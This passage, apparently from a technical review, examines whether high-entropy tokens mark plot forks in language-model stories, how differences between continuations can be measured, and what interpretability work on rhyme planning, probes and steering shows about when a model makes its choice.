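Even so, entropy is a better guide to where to branch than chance. On 500 maths problems, *Entropy-Tree* did significantly worse when it branched at random positions than at high-entropy ones. *TreeAdv* improved less in the later stages of training when it branched at the ends of sentences and paragraphs instead of at high-entropy positions. However, branching at high-entropy positions had a less consistent advantage over generating 20 separate solutions. On the same 500 problems, *Entropy-Tree* raised the share solved at least once from 80.6% to 83.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 88.4% to 85.6% with one twice the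 size.

The most recent comparison, from September 2026, is less favourable to individual tokens. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, took one solution by a 3-billion-parameter model to each problem in that year's AIME. They chose four positions in each solution and generated four new continuations from each position. They measured how often at least one of the 17 solutions to a problem was correct.

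| Where the new continuations began | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0% |
| The four highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced positions | 13.3% |
| High-entropy tokens at least 5% of the text apart | 14.0% |
| Steps with high attention weights | 14.7% |
| High-entropy tokens at least 10% of the text apart | 15.3% |
| The starts of the four sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3% |

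The highest-entropy tokens did slightly worse than evenly spaced positions, mainly because they clustered. Almost 24% of pairs of these tokens were within 5% of the text's length of each other, compared with 9% for random positions, so the model often explored the same short passage repeatedly. Forcing the tokens apart helped, but whole sentences still did better. Yu and colleagues conclude that a sentence's average entropy is a better guide to meaningful decisions than the entropy of any one token. Sentences may also do better because restarting at the beginning of one lets the model change several connected words at once.

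These differences are small. If the 2026 competition had 30 problems, like those of earlier years, five repetitions would give 150 attempts. The 12.0% and 17.3% would then be 18 and 26 successes, and chance could explain that gap.

The study also used a numerical measure of how much continuations differed in meaning. Continuations from high-entropy tokens differed from one another more than those from any other kind of position, but they didn't lead to many more correct answers. In fiction there is no correct answer to find, and a researcher may want continuations that differ. The low success rate is therefore a weaker reason against using token entropy in stories than in maths.

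The role of a high-entropy token also depends on its position in the text. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that entropy in maths solutions was higher at the beginning and end than in the middle. The researchers replaced high-entropy tokens, measured the change in accuracy, and concluded that early ones governed the outcome while late ones reflected uncertainty about the answer. This is plausible because a token can't carry more information about an outcome than the uncertainty that remains, and by the end of a solution, much of what determines the answer has already been written.

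### Why stories may be different

In a story, entropy may be an even worse guide to forks. Suppose that after "Billy woke up in a" the model gives probabilities of 0.25 each to "hotel", "motel", "spaceship" and "rocket". The entropy can be split into two parts:

H(word) = H(kind of place) + H(word | kind of place)

The token's entropy is 2 bits. One bit comes from the choice between a holiday and a space adventure, and the other comes from the choice of noun after that. Only the first choice is likely to change the plot. Token entropy combines the two kinds of choice, and fiction probably has a lot of the second kind.

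Synonyms and word order can make the next word uncertain without changing the story. A writer can begin "Slowly, Billy opened the door" or "Billy slowly opened the door", so the first word is uncertain even though the event is the same. Mathematical notation leaves less room for this. Names are an extreme case, since a choice among fifty equally likely ones has an entropy of 5.6 bits, far higher than in any of the other examples. Some names would suggest a different background or period, but many of the fifty would lead to much the same story.

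On the other hand, high-entropy tokens might fork more often in fiction than in maths. Different approaches to a maths problem can reach the same correct answer, which hides the effect of choosing between them. A story has no correct answer for its different versions to converge on, so changing a word may have more lasting effects.

A threshold taken from reasoning text probably wouldn't work in either case. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of contradictions in long stories by language models, reports average entropies of about 1.1 for two Qwen models. Whether that is in bits or nats, it is above the 0.672 nats that only a fifth of the reasoning tokens exceeded. The comparison is rough because the models and sampling settings were different, but it suggests that the reasoning threshold would select a large part of an ordinary story. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative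 Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) sets the threshold at 2.0 nats for one of its measures of fiction. Taking the top fifth of positions in each story would avoid a fixed threshold, but it would select a fifth of them even in a story with no forks.

The main entropy result in *Lost in Stories* is that passages containing an inconsistency, such as a timeline error or a contradictory detail, had a higher average entropy than the whole text, by 19% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. High entropy in a story may therefore mark a place where the model is about to contradict itself, as well as one where several good continuations are possible. The study didn't resample, so it doesn't show whether these passages contained forks. Some might have, since an error such as a dead character reappearing could change the ending, but few readers would regard that as a creative choice.

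No published study appears to have directly tested whether high entropy marks forks in fiction. The resampling experiment on short stories already produced most of the data needed for such a test. The test could check whether individual alternatives with similar probabilities fork more often where entropy is high. This would be fairer than comparing the total probability of forking words, which would be greater at high-entropy positions even if words forked at random, because those positions have more probability to divide among alternatives.

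## How can we tell that two stories went in different directions?

Two stories almost always differ in wording and in many small details, and unlike solutions to a maths problem, they have no final answers to compare. A researcher therefore has to decide which differences count. That decision determines which words are forks, so any test of whether high entropy marks forks in fiction depends on it.

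Suppose a story begins "After the funeral, Nora found a sealed letter in her father's desk. That night she", and the model's two leading candidates for the next word are "opened" and "hid". The story then continues in one of these ways (both invented):

- She opened it and learned that her father had a second family in Leeds. She put the letter on the fire and never told her brother.
- She hid it under her mattress. Her brother found it and put it on the fire, and she never learned what their father had written.

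For simplicity, this example treats all 30 continuations after each word as rewordings of the one shown. Most readers would call the two shown different stories, since Nora keeps a secret in the first and never learns it in the second. Some common measures would not detect this difference.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is a label for the ending, as in the StoryCloze experiment. If the label records whether the letter survives, both words lead to the same outcome and "hid" is not a fork. If it records whether Nora learns the secret, the distance between the outcome distributions is 1.41, the maximum. Labels are easy to check, but they capture only the differences someone thought to include.

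Text embeddings don't need categories. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Both of Nora's stories contain a letter, a father, a brother and a fire, so their vectors would probably be close. Setting one of them on a space station might move its vector further, even if the plot stayed the same.

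*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well embeddings capture plot through a competition in which each system picked which of two plot summaries was closer to a third in theme, course of action and outcome. A small general-purpose embedding model agreed with the human annotators 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best embedding system reached 72%. The cases were hard because the organisers kept only examples on which two language models disagreed. Embeddings that did better at the task also tended to group stories by genre better, so a large distance between two stories' embeddings may partly reflect a change of genre.

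A third approach sorts the continuations into clusters with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it for question answering, under the name semantic entropy. The model answers a question many times, a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy is calculated over the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to the same question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that grouping answers this way separates uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about phrasing, while token entropy mixes the two. Neither of Nora's stories implies the other, so they form two clusters and "hid" is a fork.

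Semantic entropy measures how varied a set of continuations is, not whether two sets differ. In Nora's case it is zero after both "opened" and "hid". To see the word's effect, a researcher has to cluster all 60 continuations together and compare each cluster's share of the continuations after each word.

Requiring two-way implication also works badly for real stories. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program compares each new text with the existing clusters and starts a new cluster if none matches. Two freely written stories almost never imply each other, because each has details that the other lacks, so 60 continuations would give 60 clusters of one. The straight-line distance would then be about 0.26, so no word would pass the threshold of 0.6, as in the earlier example with ten kinds of ending. Another common distance,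 half the sum of the absolute differences, would be 1, its maximum, so even "sofa" and "couch" would count as a fork.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids this problem with looser clusters, grouping answers by the distance between their embeddings. For answers to questions, this may work nearly as well as clustering by implication. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared one embedding method and two implication methods with a human's groupings, and all three agreed with the human on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. For stories, though, clusters based on embeddings would again be sensitive to setting and genre.

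The fourth approach is to take an event from one continuation and check whether something similar happens in the other. Both of Nora's stories include the burning of the letter, but only one includes the discovery of the second family. This approach is closest to how people retell a plot. However, it misses differences in tone or viewpoint, and a judge could easily treat the two fires as the same event even though a different person lights each one.

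| Measure | What it finds in Nora's two stories | Is "hid" a fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Label for whether the letter survives | The letter burns in both | No |
| Distance between embeddings | The people and objects are the same, so the distance is probably small | Probably not |
| Clusters based on two-way implication | Neither story implies the other | Yes |
| Matching of plot events | The fire matches, the discovery doesn't | Depends on the event |

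### First words and edited prompts

Measures can disagree in the same way on real output. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied the first word of a solution to a maths problem, usually something like "First" or "Let". They made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model begin with each of its 20 most likely first words. The top word had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth about 0.001%. Yet the model got 88% of problems right after the top word and 85% after the twentieth, so the choice of first word had little effect on correctness.

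Kim and No then removed the first word from each solution and measured how much the rest varied in meaning. Solutions whose first words came evenly from the top 20 varied more than those the model wrote in the usual way. The first word had a clear effect by this measure, although it had little effect by another. The twentieth word is not a forking token, because its probability is far below the 5% minimum. Kim and No tested maths and programming, not stories, but a story's opening word might have a similar effect.

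People also redirect stories by changing the prompt. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (*The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 2026) collected 24,291 groups of related story prompts from public ChatGPT logs, each showing how someone had revised a request. Of the 165,846 edits they classified, 40% concerned the plot, 14% the description of a character and 2% a character's name. These percentages roughly indicate what people who ask for stories care about, and so which labels a fork experiment should record. However, a few very active users supplied many of the prompts.

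A user's edit to a prompt differs from a fork because it doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. But it raises the same question of measurement, since changing a few words may transform the story or barely affect it. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore measured changes in wording and in meaning separately, for both the prompt and the story. They also classified the overall shape of stories before and after a series of edits. Adding or removing dialogue or setting was most strongly associated with a change of shape, and changing or removing a character's cultural background was least strongly associated with one. Deshmukh and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because automatic classification of story shapes has performed poorly in earlier tests.

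### Counting the echoes of a plot

*Echoes in AI*, by Weijia Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, presents the most developed method of matching events. One of its examples is a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 continuations from the man's question, and none resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and a bakery appeared as a landmark in 16.

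Whether "left" and "right" are a fork here again depends on the measure. The man goes down a different street in each version, but in both a policeman gives him directions.

To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment, the model writes 20 new continuations of the story so far. GPT-4 then reads each continuation and answers yes or no to whether it contains anything similar to a particular later segment of the original, disregarding details such as names, specific objects and exact dates. The share of yes answers is the echo score:

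p(i, j) = (continuations from prefix j that echo segment i) / K

Prefix j is the first j segments of the story, and K is the number of continuations, here 20. The echo scores for one segment are then combined into its Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind"):

SG(i) = −Σ λʲ ln p(i, j) / Σ λʲ

The sums run over every prefix that ends before segment i. Echoes from early prefixes count more, because an event that the model produces from the first few lines alone is more predictable than one that needs a long build-up. A decay λ below 1 produces this weighting, and Xu and colleagues set it to 0.9.

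Suppose the third segment of Nora's story is about the fire. Half of the continuations from the first segment include a similar event, and so do 80% of those from the first two segments. With a decay of 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25:

SG = (0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 0.223) / 0.75 ≈ 0.54

The Sui Generis score is a kind of surprisal for events instead of words, averaged over several starting points. An event that occurs in every continuation scores zero. In a small test of how much the score depends on wording, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 paraphrase ten human stories. The score fell by 4% on average, while perplexity, a measure based on the average surprisal of the tokens, fell by 15%.

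The main comparison used 100 human-written texts: 50 stories from Reddit and 50 plot summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3 70B (2024) wrote their own versions from the same prompts. Across about 3,700 segments, the human texts scored much higher, with an average gap of more than 6 points between human and Llama 3 stories. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score a sample of Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, so the two models shared many plot ideas.

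The size of the gap depends heavily on events with no echoes. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the highest scores in a story that Xu and colleagues print are 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so the software seems to replace zero with one in a million. An event with one echo in 20 from every prefix scores only 3.0, so a single echo can make a difference of more than ten points. Chance can strongly affect the score, because an event that occurs in 5% of continuations has a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of 20.

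More samples changed the result in one case. GPT-4 wrote a story by repeatedly drawing 100 possible next segments and keeping the one with the highest score. The story matched human-written ones when the score used 20 continuations per prefix. With 100 per prefix, it scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

The sampling settings may also exaggerate repetition. At each position, the model sampled from only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to make up at least half of the probability. If "opened" has a probability of 0.75 and "hid" 0.25, this setting always produces "opened". It would hide many forks, so it should be turned off when adapting the method to find them.

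Readers' ratings give some support to the Sui Generis score. Four people read nine stories by Llama 3 and rated each of the 159 segments from 1 (most anticipated) to 3 (most surprising). The rank correlation between the scores and the average ratings was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each person's ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.49 with the average of the other three, so the score predicted the group's view about as well as one reader could. The test involved few readers and stories from a single model, and it didn't measure whether readers preferred the surprising segments.

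### Do newer models still repeat plots?

*Echoes in AI* scored every story against continuations written by a model, which also limits its comparison between humans and models. A model's story is likely to resemble other output from that model, but human stories come from a different source, so they could have scored well even if they all had the same plot.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided this by also comparing human stories with each other. They used models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as well as smaller open ones. People read three stories written from the same prompt and chose which of two was closer to the third. When the third was by a model, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. When the third was by a human, they still chose a model's story over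 another human's 73% of the time, although this comes from only 11 sets of stories.

In a larger automated comparison, a human story was closer to another human's than to a model's only 31% of the time. For most of the larger models, the equivalent figure for two stories by the same model was 80% to 90%. Showing the models earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible had little effect. Raising the temperature was tested only on small models, and it had little effect on those trained on human preferences.

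Counting words is a simpler way to find repetition. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four smaller current models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, prompts such as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 88% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and the name Elias in 26.5%. A judge that disregards names and objects might miss much of this repetition, even though a reader would notice it within a few stories.

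Newer models seem to have the same problem, and it isn't limited to English. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of popular Chinese models, experts divided continuations of novels into setting, character and storyline, and the plots were very similar when compared automatically.

The result still depends on the method of comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalyses a broader claim that models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. It finds no improvement in the 2025–26 models on the original measure. However, other ways of grouping the answers weaken the claim's main example, so the paper disputes how much that measure shows. Asking for more creative output also raised the measured diversity, though it may have lowered quality.

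Part of the similarity may also come from the prompt. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) analysed 51,240 stories by five models, using 213 features such as the narrator's viewpoint and the order of events. The stories and features came from *StoryScope* (2026), which found that AI stories were more linear and had tidier causes and effects than human ones. Stories by different models from the same prompt were 41% closer than stories from different prompts on similar subjects. Sedaghat Payam doesn't attribute this to the models alone, because a shared prompt can determine a lot of the story.

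Continuations in a fork experiment have much in common because they all follow the same opening, so a raw distance between them means little without a baseline. We need to compare the distance between an "opened" story and a "hid" story with the usual distance between two "opened" stories. If the two distances are about the same, the measure detected no effect from the choice of word.

### Can a language model judge similarity?

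The echo score relies on GPT-4's judgement of whether two events are similar. To check that judgement, Xu and colleagues asked four people the same question about 20 pairs of plot segments. GPT-4's answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average human answer, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.23 for a measure based on shared phrases. The four people agreed only moderately with one another, and with only 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.94.

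Low agreement between people limits how accurate any judge can be. In Hatzel and colleagues' competition, annotators' agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they chose whichever story came first 58% of the time. The best system, which used a language model, matched the final human labels in 78% of cases. The organisers estimate that a single annotator would do about as well.

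On the easier comparisons by Thennal D K and Hatzel, people agreed with each other 86% of the time and GPT-5 agreed with them 81% of the time. Embeddings reached 82% when GPT-5 first reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes. The best embedding system in the competition used a similar step. Embeddings may therefore do poorly in large part because they are usually applied to the full text, including its descriptions of scenery.

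Even a fairly accurate judge can miss forks. Suppose it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the event occurred. If the event occurs in 75% of continuations after one word and 25% after another, the measured rates will be 70% and 30%. The difference shrinks from 50 points to 40, which is below the 42 points needed to pass the threshold of 0.6.

Errors that depend on the candidate word are worse, because they can make a fork appear where there is none. A judge that sees "hid" might be more likely to label the story as containing a secret, whatever happens next. Removing the candidate word before the judge reads the continuation, as Kim and No did with the first word of each solution, would reduce this risk.

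### From segments to tokens

A Sui Generis score describes a passage of 30 or 50 words, while a fork is a single token. A high score means the model rarely produces a similar event, but it doesn't show which word made the event possible. That word may be several segments earlier.

The echo scores are more useful for this before they are averaged. For one event, the scores from successive prefixes form a coarse version of the outcome curve that Bigelow and colleagues drew token by token. In the fire example, the chance of a fire rose from 50% to 80% during the second segment, so something in those words made it more likely. A researcher could then resample every token in that segment and measure how often the fire occurs. Fifty words are about 65 tokens, so testing two candidates per position, with 30 continuations each, would require about 3,900 continuations. Testing every token of a 500-word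 story would require ten times as many.

At each token, the test would compare how often an event follows each candidate word. For a more realistic example than before, suppose Nora learns about the second family in 27 of 30 continuations after "opened" and 3 of 30 after "hid". The distance is √2 × 0.8, or about 1.13, so "hid" is a fork for this event. If the letter burns in 20 continuations after "opened" and 19 after "hid", the distance is only 0.05, so "hid" is not a fork for the fire. The test would produce a list of the events that each word affects, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

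Testing many events makes false positives more likely. With 20 events and one alternative word at each of 200 positions, there are 4,000 comparisons, and chance alone could produce a few differences large enough to pass the threshold. A researcher could check these differences by sampling new continuations.

Searching for jumps between segments would also miss forks at unlikely words, because the outcome curve barely moves when the story passes them. To estimate how many forks the search misses, a researcher would have to test every token in some segments where the curve stays flat.

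## Is the choice made at the forking token or before it?

Suppose resampling shows that Nora's story forks where she either "opened" or "hid" the letter. This doesn't show whether the model made its choice at that word. The random draw may settle the direction, and the network may have worked out nothing about either story until one of the words is sampled. The earlier text may already have settled the direction, so that the word only reveals it. Or the network may hold plans for both stories, and the draw picks one.

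### What resampling can separate

In the earlier example, Nora learned her father's secret in 90% of continuations after "opened" and 10% after "hid". If "opened" has a probability of 0.75 and "hid" 0.25, her chance of learning it is 70% before the model samples either word. The table compares this with a story whose direction is already settled.

| Possibility | Chance that Nora learns the secret, before the draw | After "opened" | After "hid" |
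|---|---|---|---|
| The draw settles the direction | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| The earlier text has settled it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The network holds two plans and the draw picks one | 70% | 90% | 10% |

In the second row, Nora finds out even if she hides the letter, perhaps because her brother reads it and tells her, so "hid" is not a forking token. If the story turned at a particular word, the step in the outcome curve is at that earlier word.

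The first and third rows are identical, and more samples wouldn't separate them. The chance of a word and an ending occurring together can be split in two ways:

p(word) × p(ending | word) = p(ending) × p(word | ending)

The left side describes a model that draws a word and then finds a story to fit it. The right side describes one that gives 70% weight to a plan in which Nora learns the secret and 30% to a plan in which she doesn't. "Opened" has a probability of about 96% under the first plan and 25% under the second, so its overall probability is again about 75%. Both descriptions predict the same continuations in the same proportions, so the evidence for plans has to come from inside the network.

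Resampling can at least rule out a secret decision. A human author may know Nora's fate from the start and leave no sign of it in the opening pages. But in ordinary sampling, a model's activations depend only on the text so far, so they are the same (apart from small rounding differences) each time a researcher returns to that point. If those activations already determined the ending, the continuations would show it. For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the text so far includes the reasoning, even if the reader never sees it.

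### What the random number does

To draw a word, the sampler can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generate a random number. "Opened" covers the range from 0 to 0.75 and "hid" covers the rest, so 0.81 gives "hid". The network computed the probabilities, but the 0.81 came from a random number generator, which has no information about Nora or the letter.

A study of the network could therefore explain why "hid" had a 25% chance, why "ate" had almost none, and how the model built the rest of the story around "hid". It couldn't explain why the model wrote "hid" this time and not "opened", because that depended on a random number, even if the network had prepared both stories in detail.

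Greedy decoding is an exception. It uses no random number and always selects "opened", the most probable token, so explaining the probabilities also explains the word.

### Forks at minor words

Bigelow and colleagues thought that forks at unremarkable words would suggest that models decide on an outcome as they write each token, without planning it first. In one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation whose value, 8.9 m/s², was the correct answer. When it came to write the result, the first digit had a 54% probability of being 9 and a 29% probability of being 8. The model wrote 9.8, and the outcome distribution then concentrated on that wrong answer. In a school maths problem whose correct answer was 21, the most likely final answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

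In the earlier trivia question about an actress, some words also only reveal the outcome. After the outcome had settled on Mia Sara, the model made a second false statement, about a film she wasn't in.

Bigelow and colleagues use the same idea to contrast a person and a model that each say "hole" instead of "hotel". On this interpretation, the person has usually formed an intention before speaking and can return to it, while the model has no such intention. They acknowledge that people may also fork when they make up a story one sentence at a time, and that a model with a hidden chain of reasoning might be different.

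But the network may still have prepared something before a fork at a minor word. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks could occur if the model were considering two outcomes and each made a different phrase more likely, which is the third possibility. The physics and maths examples rule out a settled direction at those tokens, but the model could have had either two plans or none.

A minor word can depend on a later word that the model has already planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" next, a model needs some representation of "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features for the planned noun,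 and switching these off made "an" less likely. In smaller models that had wrongly written "a", amplifying the corresponding features made "an" more likely. If a story forked between "a" and "an", sampling the article could be choosing between two nouns that the model had already represented.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of longer plans because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could pick the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

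In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a separate network to break the model's activations into about 30 million features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

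The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. The words before the ending changed too, so the line still made sense.

The presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" looks like the third possibility, with two endings available at once, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The 70% result shows only that the model can write towards a word when someone adds it, not that it usually does so unprompted. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the researchers don't report the steering strength. In his own experiments on small open models, the best strength varied 25-fold.

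Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for calling an internal representation a plan. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word or idea (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough, since a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future output but doesn't need to plan it.

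They tested both conditions on couplets by suppressing the features for one rhyme and amplifying those for another at the end of the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while it normally rhymes successfully about 60% of the time. So it planned forward, at least for the sound of the rhyme. To test backward planning, they took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word, and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both kinds of line, so the words written under steering had not prepared for that rhyme any better than the original ones.

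Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line then used that rhyme. Jacopin made the same kind of replacement in a much smaller model.

| Model | Intervention at the line break | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Adding a feature for a chosen word | The line ended with that word in 70% of cases |
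| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Activations from a couplet with another rhyme | Up to 63% of lines took the other rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | The same | Almost no lines took it |
| Gemma 2 2B (Jacopin) | The same | 11 of 1,260 lines took it, compared with 4 without the intervention |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, but the difference between large models is too big to be due to chance. Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used that information. Qwen and Llama continued to rely on the last word of the first line, which had already set the rhyme.

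Jacopin also added features for a rhyming word at the line break, as the Anthropic researchers had done. In one model, this changed the next word instead of the rhyme at the end of the line. The rhyming word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and he used a different method from Anthropic's to find features, so he describes the result as limiting where the original finding applies, not refuting it.

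The particular word matters more to creative choice than the sound. The first line of a couplet restricts the rhyme, but whether the second line ends with "rabbit" or "habit" changes what the poem is about. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of many open models, found that steering towards a particular word was less effective than steering towards a rhyme. Trying to switch the ending between "night" and "light" changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20% in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 50% in one with 27 billion.

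It's also uncertain how much of this applies to prose, which rarely has a fixed target like a rhyme. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that activations predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. This doesn't rule out plans for a plot, which could be carried out in many different words. Hanna and Ameisen steered 100 openings of simple children's stories using features from their couplets that promote a specific word, such as "night". Larger models more often wrote a phrase that prepared for the word, such as "in the night", but few outputs included the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it. Planning a three-word phrase also requires looking much less far ahead than planning a plot event, such as whether Nora learns the secret.

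### Predicting and steering the outcome

Zur and colleagues studied outcomes instead of single words. This is closer to the question about Nora, although their texts were solutions to reasoning problems. For ten of the Llama solutions they had resampled, they trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the outcome distribution at each token from Llama's activations at that token.

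A successful probe could simply be picking up what the text says. If half a solution has been calculating a loss, any competent reader would expect the answer to be a loss. Zur and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual distributions:

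| Basis of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations on the same text | 0.19 |
| Always predicting the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Treating all answers as equally likely | 1.53 |

Most of the improvement over guessing came from information that another model could also get from the text. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations contain extra information about where its own solution is going, but the evidence is weak. Gemma is a smaller model and may have extracted less from the text. Zur and colleagues also tested the probes on held-out positions that apparently came from the same solutions as the training positions, and neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same outcome distribution.

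Even a perfect probe wouldn't distinguish the first possibility from the third, because the activations at "opened" or "hid" could encode a 70% chance that Nora learns the secret without containing any plan for how she learns it.

Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. They averaged the activations from 500 solutions that reached that answer and subtracted the average for 500 that didn't. They added this difference to the model's activations from one token onward, generated ten continuations, and measured how much more often the model gave the chosen answer. In the earlier bookseller problem, steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", and had almost no effect after that.

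Across the whole solution, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the chosen answer's probability without steering. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain. This fits the drop after "loss", where the draw or the text had closed off the other path. But the correlation comes from a single problem, and it can't hold over the whole range of probabilities, because steering can add only one percentage point to an answer that is already 99% likely.

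A similar experiment on Nora's story could steer the model towards her learning the secret, once just before "opened" or "hid" and once a few words after. If steering worked before the word but not after it, the word would have ruled out an option that had been open until then. The result wouldn't show whether the network had represented that option as a plan.

### Randomness before the first word

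If a model does hold several plans, it might do better to pick one at random before it starts writing than to settle on one by sampling word by word. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue for this in tasks that need several random decisions to fit together. One of their examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to find the punchline first, even though it comes last, because only "sneakers" connects "shoes" and "spies".

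They turned this into artificial tasks in which originality is easy to measure. In the simplest, a network of links connects parents to their children, and the model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The parent corresponds to the punchline. In a second task, the model has to find three points that are all connected to each other. In the other two, it has to write a jumbled list of links that can be rearranged into a circle in one task and a line in the other. Nagarajan and colleagues compare the rearrangement to how a story resolves its conflict. Two lists with different points but the same rearrangement count as duplicates, as two stories with the same plot but different names might.

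The score is the share of outputs that are valid, new and different from one another:

score = (number of distinct valid outputs not in the training data) / (number of outputs)

If a model writes 100 outputs and 60 are valid, but 20 of those are copies from the training data and another 10 are repeats, the score is 30/100, or 0.3.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes the first task harder than necessary. A model that picks the parent first only has to learn which children belong to which parent, which is 1,000 links for 10 parents with 100 children each. But during training, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can work out the parent from them and never learns to choose it in advance. It then has to learn which children can follow which others, about 100,000 pairs.

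The results are consistent with this argument. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored nearly five times as high on the first two tasks, and copied less from its training data, when it was also trained to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the earlier ones.

Their second change was to put a meaningless random string, called a seed, in front of each training example. To generate something new, they gave the model a new seed. Even with greedy decoding, different seeds produced varied and original results. In the Gemma model, seeds gave the highest scores, while temperature sampling without them scored almost zero because the model kept repeating itself. In a much smaller model, seeds were competitive with temperature sampling. The seeds' advantage in that model depended, on two of the four tasks, on a common setting that limits sampling to the 50 most likely tokens.

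Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand why arbitrary strings help, but they suggest two reasons. One is that a seed lets the network develop a single idea. Without a seed, the probability of each next word has to combine all the plans z that are still possible:

p(word) = Σ p(z) × p(word | z)

If the network held both of Nora's stories, it would need to make this calculation at "opened" or "hid". It would have to work out what each plan would say next and how much weight to give it, then repeat this at the following word. The other suggestion is that a seed lets the model coordinate several decisions in advance. With separate draws, the model could pick "shoes" and "spies" and be left with no good punchline.

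With a seed and greedy decoding, the model samples no words. The seed determines the whole text before the first word is generated, and the network's mechanism can explain every word given that seed. To study why two outputs differ, a researcher would have to compare their seeds instead of looking for the sampled word where they diverged.

Nobody knows whether this would work for stories. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that their tasks cover only a few of the skills creativity requires, and that seeds may not help with realistic data. The method also requires special training, so adding a random string to an existing chatbot's story prompt would be a different experiment.

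## How could a fork be used to study the mechanism of a creative choice?

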